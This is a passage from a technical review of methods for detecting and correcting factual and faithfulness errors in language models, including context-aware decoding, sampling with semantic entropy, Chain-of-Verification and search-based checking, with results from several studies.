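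The second drawback is that the model loses knowledge it needs when it has no document. Without the document, suppression raised the perplexity of correct answers from 28 to 262, and after training it was infinite, meaning the model gave some correct answers essentially no chance. The training penalty encourages this because the model can reduce the penalty by making the right answer less likely without the document. But Huang and colleagues measured perplexity only on questions that the model had answered wrongly without the document. A test on questions it had answered correctly would show how much useful knowledge it lost. Developers could limit the damage by turning the changes off when a request has no document.

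A text can also make a model abandon a correct answer without contradicting that answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, added misleading passages to factual questions. One question was when the US normalized relations with China (January 1, 1979). The passage mentions only a major announcement in 1978. A model that had answered correctly changed its answer to 1978 when given this passage. On a sample of 100 such questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 50 percent without the passages to 29 percent with them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini also lost accuracy on misleading passages.

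That loss occurred with ordinary decoding, and context-aware decoding tended to make it worse. In one example, the passage said that Michael Gambon took over as Dumbledore after the first actor died. When asked who played Dumbledore next, the model correctly answered Gambon with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

Tao and Agrawal's method uses the prediction without the text when the text barely changes the prediction and the model is confident without it. Otherwise it normally uses the prediction with the text, and it blends the two for only 1 to 2 percent of tokens. On test sets that combined misleading, redundant and helpful passages, it beat plain context-aware decoding by 27.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.7 points for the 70B version. However, the misleading and redundant passages in those sets came with questions that the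 model had answered correctly and confidently, and they had tuned the method on the 8B model's sets. On the sample of 100 misleading passages, which included questions the model had got wrong, the method reached only 31 percent, two points above ordinary decoding.

The scoring also treats the remembered answer as the right one, although the prompt limited the model to the references. Under that instruction, "January 1, 1979" is true but unsupported, and the model should have replied that the passage doesn't give the date. The method is therefore better suited to an assistant whose users want the truth from any source than to a tool that must report what a document contains. It also offers little protection against a convincing false document, because such a document changes the model's predictions so much that the method favors the text.

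## Sampling several answers and comparing them

Sampling does not require a document, unlike rereading one or giving it more weight. Software asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers. The answers can differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one.

Even the best models don't answer easy questions correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how often a model gets easy questions right on every try. The top score was 92.4 percent.

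### Three ways to compare answers

In a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency, the software returns the most common answer. This suits math problems, where different lines of reasoning can end in the same number.

Voting doesn't work for a biography, because no two samples will match word for word. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, samples more versions of a passage and checks whether they support or contradict each sentence of the original. If the original gives a birth year of 1971 and the others give 1968, 1974 and 1980, the year has little support. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a check that needs less computation, which flags words in the original that are rare in the other samples. But counting words can't distinguish "Smith hired Jones" from "Jones hired Smith".

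Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version based on counts. If $K$ answers fall into $M$ groups, and group $k$ contains $|C_k|$ of them, then

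$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and $\ln K$ if no two do.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Two of the four answers mean Toronto, so

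$$H = -\left(\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac14\right) = 1.04$$

The maximum entropy for four answers is 1.39. A vote would return Toronto, which is wrong, but the high entropy at least signals a problem. If the model had answered Toronto all four times, the entropy would have been 0, the same as if it had correctly answered Ottawa all four times.

Farquhar and colleagues' main version uses token probabilities instead of counts. Counting worked about as well, and it needs only the text of the answers. Either version can group answers incorrectly. For example, Llama 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

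### When a vote helps

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a particular question 60 percent of the time. The chance that this answer wins a majority of five independent samples is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.683$$

If one wrong answer appears 60 percent of the time instead, it wins the vote about 68 percent of the time, and the right answer wins at most about 32 percent of the time. More samples make the more common answer even more likely to win.

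| How often the model gives each answer | Right answer wins, 5 samples | Right answer wins, 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 60% | 68% | 85% |
| Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 32% | 15% |
| Right answer 40%, wrong answers never repeat | 66% | Nearly 100% |

In the last row, the right answer needs to appear only twice to win. Arbitrary guesses are somewhat like this. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so even a right answer that came up only occasionally might have won a vote among more answers. A misconception learned from many web pages is more like the middle row, because the model tends to repeat it.

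Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong.

The 60 percent in the table applies to a single question. A model that gets 60 percent of a benchmark right might answer the same questions correctly every time and the rest wrongly every time, in which case voting would not change its score.

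SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times* describes a study in which ChatGPT gave consistent results across ten identical prompts in about 73 percent of cases but correctly identified false statements only 16.4 percent of the time. If the 16.4 percent rate is an average over the ten tries, at most 27 percent of the false statements could have received six or more correct answers, so a majority vote would have left most of these mistakes in place.

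### Detection scores for knowledge errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, including versions of Llama 2, and five sets of questions, taking ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.687 for a hidden-state probe. They counted every wrong answer as an error, including answers that were consistently wrong, which the method was not designed to catch.

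For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and labeled 150 claims in them as true or false. Software turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Comparing the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

In 2025, Kang and colleagues found similar scores for somewhat newer models. The table compares semantic entropy with stated confidence, where the model rates its own answer from 0 to 100.

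| AUC | Trivia | School math | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3 8B, stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated confidence | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

Semantic entropy did better on math, but stated confidence did better on biographies and, for GPT-4o mini, on trivia. Stated confidence also needs only one short extra reply, so sampling several answers is not always worthwhile.

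Overall scores like these hide a large difference between errors that vary and errors that repeat. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets.

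| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors is about as low as it can be, and correct answers can't score much lower. The other detectors' weaker results are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them.

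Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues in today's largest models, sampling will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

Asking a different model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

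### Errors made with high certainty

A repeated error need not come from a misconception. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small open models consistently answered correctly, then added a preamble to each. In one preamble, a user writing like a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test on which guessing is better than not answering. With the preambles added, the models answered some of the questions incorrectly.

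They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as certain. *HACK* reports 9 to 43 percent for such errors with more realistic prompts.

Repeated sampling with the same preamble may never expose such an error, yet the model answered correctly without the preamble. The wrong answers under the two preambles also overlapped by only 30 to 50 percent. Varying the prompt's wording should therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling misses. Raising the temperature would also produce more variety, but *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* warns that aggressive sampling can make the output unstable.

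### Chatbot answers that change from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the consistency of leading public chatbots by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when they worded the question differently.

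Full Fact found that many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. It found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current. Several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and comparing chatbots' answers won't reveal a mistake they share.

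A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next for reasons other than chance. In an earlier trial, reported in August 2026, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong information. The corrected answers probably came from a newly found source. Ten samples taken within one minute would have missed the later correction and might all have repeated the mistake.

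### Faithfulness errors

Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages supplied with some of their questions because the models answered too accurately when given them, so their results apply to stored knowledge. Sampling can also reveal a faithfulness error if two answers are close in probability. For example, if a document says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 but the model's stored knowledge makes 1934 more likely, its answers may split between the two years.

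Misreadings caused by a passage's wording are harder to catch. Suppose the history says that the bridge "reopened in 1934 after repairs, having first carried traffic in March 1932". Asked when the bridge opened, a model may match "opened" to "reopened" and answer 1934. Layout can have the same effect. Software that turns a table into plain text might produce "Opened Repaired 1932 1934", which puts 1932 next to "Repaired", so the model may take 1934 as the opening date.

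Every sample starts from the same text and weights, so the model calculates the same probabilities for the first token each time, and only the random choice differs. If the wording leads the model to give the wrong year, 1934, a probability of 90 percent, that year wins a majority vote of five samples 99 percent of the time, and all five agree on it 59 percent of the time. To expose the error, a tester has to change the input, for instance by rewording the question or restoring the table's rows.

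Summaries create two further problems. Good summaries of the same document include different details, so a detail the document supports may appear in only one sample and look fabricated. The model can also add the same unsupported detail to every sample. If a document about the bridge's steelwork gives no opening year but the model adds 1932 every time, SelfCheckGPT would count the year as supported by the samples.

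There is less evidence about how well sampling detects faithfulness errors. Li and colleagues' *OpenHalDet* comparison included SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, and most of its detectors were weaker on summaries. *SEReDeEP* (2025) applies semantic entropy to RAGTruth and another set of answers based on retrieved text, and compares the results with those of SelfCheckGPT and other methods. But it trained probes using entropy values obtained by prompting DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are weak evidence about how well variation in a model's own samples would work.

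Agreement between sampled answers is not evidence that the document supports them. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) makes this argument and proposes comparing each claim with the retrieved text, which avoids the problem. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did fairly well at comparing RAGTruth summaries with their articles.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* points out that trained detectors need a lot of labeled data and that judge models are expensive to run. Sampling needs no labels, so it may still be useful as an initial screen. But even an answer with a low entropy score should be compared with its document.

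### Correcting an error, and what sampling costs

High entropy shows that a model's answers disagree, but not which answer is right. When entropy is high, software can abstain, fetch a document or ask a person. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats detection and repair as separate stages.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods, including SelfCheckGPT, and measured detection and correction separately. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B closed-book factual questions, then repeated each question with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any attempt produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none did and the model never expressed uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite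 way, for errors that vary.

With ten wordings per question, 62 percent of the errors were recoverable in this sense and 36 percent were persistent. In the other 2 percent, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. The seven methods based on uncertainty missed roughly a third of both the recoverable and the persistent errors. They corrected 29.5 percent of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9 percent of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the persistent errors.

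The label "recoverable" is generous, because the median share of wordings that produced the right answer was only 17 percent for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama. A vote would usually miss a right answer that rare unless the wrong answers varied widely. With so many attempts, some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses.

When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share of cases in which they expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. However, a question counted as uncertain if the model expressed doubt in even one attempt, so its other attempts may still have been wrong. The uncertainty-based methods missed half of the remaining persistent errors. They also gave their highest average scores to the uncertain group, so a detector can look effective partly because it flags answers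 where the model would have expressed doubt anyway.

Sampling ten answers requires generating about ten times as much text as one answer, including any written reasoning. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 calls to another model. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group of answers with the same meaning usually takes fewer calls. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists the extra computation as a drawback of sampling, along with the risk of missing repeated errors.

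*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a statistical estimate that needs fewer samples, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal states. Both still estimate how much the answers vary, so neither is likely to catch an error that the model repeats every time. For such errors, the effort is probably better spent on finding a reliable document.

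## Verification passes with and without a source

Sampling compares whole answers with one another. A verification pass takes a single draft answer, checks its claims one by one and then revises the draft. It usually has four steps:

1. Split the draft into separate claims. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934 and carries trains" contains two.
2. Write a question for each claim, such as "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?"
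3. Answer each question separately.
4. Compare the answers with the draft, and correct or remove the claims that disagree with them.

The source of the answers in step 3 matters a lot. The checker may rely only on a model's stored knowledge, or it may also use the text supplied with the request or a search engine.

### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification, an early version of this procedure, used no documents or search. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B, an open model, write the draft, the checking questions, the answers and the revision. Their example is a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft list included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The answers to the checking questions give their birthplaces as Chicago and Boston, so the final list leaves both out.

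A model can therefore have a fact in its weights and still contradict it in a longer answer. On lists of this kind, Llama answered about 70 percent of the checking questions correctly, but only about 17 percent of the names in its drafts were correct. Some of this gap may come from the direction of the question, which also mattered in the WikiProfile tests. To write the list, a model has to recall people born in a given city, while the checking question gives it a person and asks for the city.

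Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions of the method:

- **Joint:** one prompt produces the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** a separate prompt answers all the questions without seeing the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, which contains neither the draft nor the other answers.
- **Factor+revise:** after the factored step, further prompts compare each answer with the draft and mark any inconsistencies before the model rewrites it.

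They tested three of these on short biographies. The table gives the FActScore, the share of facts that an automatic checker found to be true. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the other figures.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
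| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the false facts and cost only about half a true fact per biography.

The loss of correct answers was larger for lists. On 56 questions asking for people born in particular cities, the two-step version reduced the false names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also reduced the correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The share of names that were correct rose from 17 to 36 percent. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but it would matter to a user who wanted a complete list.

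### Why the checker should not see the draft

If the draft is in the context when a model answers a checking question, the model can copy a mistake from the draft and so confirm it. Without the draft, the model has to recall the fact again. On the city lists, 29 percent of names were correct in the joint version, which keeps the draft in context. Hiding the draft raised this to 36 percent in the two-step version and 32 percent in the factored version.

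In the biography test, hiding the draft raised the score by 2.9 points, and adding the explicit comparison raised it by another 7.7. But the comparison used answers that the model had produced without seeing the draft, so the result doesn't show how well a comparison would work if the model had seen the draft while answering.

A yes-or-no question such as "Did the bridge open in 1934?" can also reveal the draft's answer, unlike an open question such as "When did the bridge open?" On a harder set of lists, 19 percent of the names were correct with yes-or-no questions and 22 percent with open questions. That difference is small for only 55 lists, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement whether or not it was right.

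Newer models also repeat their earlier mistakes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. Some of these models may have recalled the same wrong reference twice instead of copying it from the first answer. In either case, checking an answer in a new conversation is better than asking the model in the same conversation whether it is sure.

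### An invented example with 100 claims

In a hypothetical example, a draft contains 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A checker flags 80 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones, and software deletes everything it flags. The software therefore deletes 8 false claims and 9 true ones, leaving 2 false claims in the draft.

Now suppose that the checker has learned some of the same falsehoods as the writer, perhaps because they are the same model. It passes every claim that repeats one of those falsehoods, and otherwise works as before.

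| Checker | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims removed | Claims left | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares none of the false beliefs | 8 | 2 | 9 | 83 | 2.4% |
| Shares half of them | 4 | 6 | 9 | 87 | 6.9% |
| Shares all of them | 0 | 10 | 9 | 91 | 11.0% |

In the last row, the pass makes the answer worse, because it removes only true claims. More generally, let $r$ be the share of claims that are false, $s$ the share of false claims that the checker flags and $f$ the share of true claims that it flags. After deletion, the share of false claims is

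$$r' = \frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+(1-r)(1-f)}$$

This is lower than $r$ only if $s$ is greater than $f$. A checker that is no more likely to flag a false claim than a true one only shortens the answer.

Even the best checker in the table flags 9 true claims and 8 false ones, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. The software could look up the 17 flagged claims instead. If the lookups were always right, the answer would keep all 90 true claims, gain 8 corrected ones and still contain 2 false ones. But if the checker had all the same factual errors as the writer, it would flag only true claims, and all 10 false claims would remain.

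A model that rewrites the flagged claims from memory may replace one error with another. At the 29.5 percent correction rate that Kim and colleagues found for recoverable errors, rewriting would correct about two of the eight errors caught in the first row. A detector's accuracy therefore poorly predicts how many errors remain after revision.

### What each checker can detect

The three checkers do not all test for the same thing. The table assumes that a search finds an accurate page and that the model has reliably learned that the bridge opened in 1932.

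| The supplied document gives | The draft gives | Checker with its own knowledge | Checker with the document | Checker with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1934 | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| 1934 | 1934 | Flags it | Passes it | Flags it |
| 1934 | 1932 | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it |
| No year | 1932 | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it |

A checker that has only the source document tests whether the document supports the claim. A checker that uses its own knowledge or a search tests whether the claim is true, so it would "correct" a faithful summary of a mistaken document. The checker with only the document would leave the mistake in place.

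In this table, the checker with its own knowledge does as well as the one with search, but only because that knowledge includes the date.

### Checking without a source

Reviewing its own answers unaided can make a model less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of review. In the "stopped when right" rows, the researchers used the known correct answers to end the process as soon as the model was right.

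| Model and condition | GSM8K (school math) | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, reviewed | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, stopped when right | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, reviewed | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, stopped when right | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

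Some earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used correct answers in this way. That prevents a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and it makes guessing look like correction. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question, a program could have reached 87.9 percent by trying two of the other four options at random whenever GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong. That is close to the 89.7 percent in the table.

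Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-4 Turbo lost at most three points after two rounds of review with any of three prompts, and a loss that small could be chance on 200 questions. So the results are stronger evidence that review didn't help than that it always does harm.

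Some reported gains from self-correction came from giving the model better instructions in the review than in the original request. On a writing task with fixed requirements, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and the same correction procedure lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test also has to account for the extra responses the model generates. With nine responses per math problem, a majority vote scored 88.2 percent, while a debate among copies of a model scored 83.0 percent.

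These results are compatible with those for Chain-of-Verification. Huang and colleagues mostly tested reasoning, and they asked the model for a general review of its first answer while that answer was still in view. Chain-of-Verification asked narrow factual questions that the model could often answer correctly, and its drafts contained many more errors to remove. Of the three test sets, HotpotQA comes closest to testing stored knowledge, but that test used only 100 questions.

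Current reasoning models can check their own work before they answer, but the evidence that this prevents fabrications is mixed. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced medical hallucinations in 86.4 percent of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6 to over 97 percent. The paper attributes the gains to self-verification, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking, because reasoning may also have helped the models recall facts or work through the questions. Physicians traced 64 to 72 percent of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge.

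Fan and colleagues varied how much two models reasoned about legal questions. GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims 46.4 percent of the time without reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent with a medium amount and 25.7 percent with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at the three settings tested. Averaged over the whole benchmark, DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its ordinary one (76.8 against 75.8 percent). Unlike Vectara's hallucination rate, the rates for legal questions are shares of individual claims, so a longer answer does not automatically raise them.

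A checker without a source is likely to be least useful on obscure facts. On a set of short questions in *HalluHard*, models were more likely to abstain if a painting or paper was invented than if it was real but little known. Models apparently guessed more when they had some knowledge of the subject, and a checker with the same partial knowledge may accept the guess. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, especially in fields such as engineering that depend on detailed and often updated information.

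A check without a source can also make the opposite mistake and reject true claims about recent events. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) gives one anecdotal example. A small firm's news filter reported an Anthropic release about AI agents operating laboratory equipment. A review done without looking up the release flagged it as a probable fabrication, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser sounded invented. Opening the page confirmed that the release was real.

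### Checking against the supplied text

To compare a claim with a document, a model needs to know only enough about the subject to understand both, so a small model can do it well. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that decides whether a document supports a claim and explains why.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a verdict and an explanation for each claim in a labeled set. One filter removed examples with wrong verdicts, a second removed those whose explanations did not make Llama 3.1 8B more confident in the right verdict, and a third kept the examples varied. The detector was trained on the remaining examples and then went through reinforcement learning. It earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict.

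The table gives average macro-F1 over 12 tasks. Macro-F1 combines how well a detector recognizes supported claims with how well it recognizes unsupported ones. The cost is for about 1,200 claims.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.3 | Not given |

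The detector FaithLens matches GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost, which makes it practical to check every claim in a long answer. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, and GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 tasks.

Si and colleagues also tried splitting claims into smaller facts before checking them, which is the first step of a verification pass. This barely changed the results, and FaithLens went from 86.4 to 86.6. Splitting had helped HHEM much more on FaithBench, where the detector started with whole summaries. Splitting probably matters less when each input is already a single claim.

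The explanations could help with revision, since a writer needs to know what is wrong with a claim to fix it. GPT-4.1 rated them highly for readability, helpfulness and information, but an explanation that only stated the right verdict with confidence might also have earned the training reward. Si and colleagues measured detection and the quality of explanations, but did not test whether a writing model produced fewer unsupported claims after reading the explanations. Researchers could test this by giving a writing model drafts and explanations, then counting the supported and unsupported claims before and after revision, much as the biography test did for true and false facts.

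A checker given a source document can still rely on its own stored knowledge, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Qi and colleagues' tests. Developers should therefore test whether a checker flags true statements that the source doesn't support before relying on it to keep summaries faithful.

### Checking with search

Search works very well for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 percent of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3 percent of that benchmark's questions are thought to contain errors. They built *HalluHard* to test longer answers about less accessible details.

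The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

For the three subjects other than programming, a judge model takes five claims from each answer. It searches for the cited source, opens the full text where possible, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

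For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and a single one fails the whole answer. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models tested both with and without search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
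| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly reduced hallucination rates on research and medical questions. Rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming, possibly by chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists a rate of about 30 percent for both models with search, but the paper's average for GPT-5.2 is 38.2 percent. Newer models have since replaced both.

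The benchmark counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so it measures how well models use and identify their sources more than whether their claims are true. A rate of 75 percent therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0 percent of the time on whether the source was correct and 87.9 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

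### How search turns knowledge errors into faithfulness errors

Suppose a model doesn't know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and guesses 1934, which is a knowledge error. With search, it finds a page that says the bridge opened in 1932 and was repaired in 1934, but it still answers 1934 and cites the page. The answer is now also a faithfulness error, and the citation makes it look more reliable.

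*HalluHard*'s results suggest that this shift is common. The next table divides errors on research questions into claims whose source was wrong or nonexistent and claims whose source was real but did not support them. The rate for the second group is the total rate minus the rate for the first.

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent source | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
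| With search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| With search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 cited a real source that did not support its claim, but it halved how often Opus 4.5 did so. Such claims made up a larger share of each model's errors with search, rising from 63 to 88 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 54 to 76 percent for Opus 4.5.

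Without search, a model makes a claim of this kind from its memory of what a paper contains. With search, it may have misread the page, or it may have seen only a short excerpt and filled in the rest from memory. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which may explain part of the difference between them. To separate misreading from gap filling, researchers would need a record of the text each model received.

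Models can also invent missing details when they have the whole page. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a small test from September 2026 in which models had to extract details from web pages that lacked some of them. For example, a page might give the date of its last update but no publication date. The models invented 70.7 percent of the missing details by default, and 20.2 percent when the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's inventions fell from 30 in 36 cases to 6. The test comes from a commercial marketplace and ran only once per model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

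When a model misreports a page it has already found, the claim needs a further check against that page, because more searching won't correct it. A detector such as FaithLens could do this with little compute if the software keeps the page's full text. A search system that saves only links and short excerpts doesn't keep enough text for the check.
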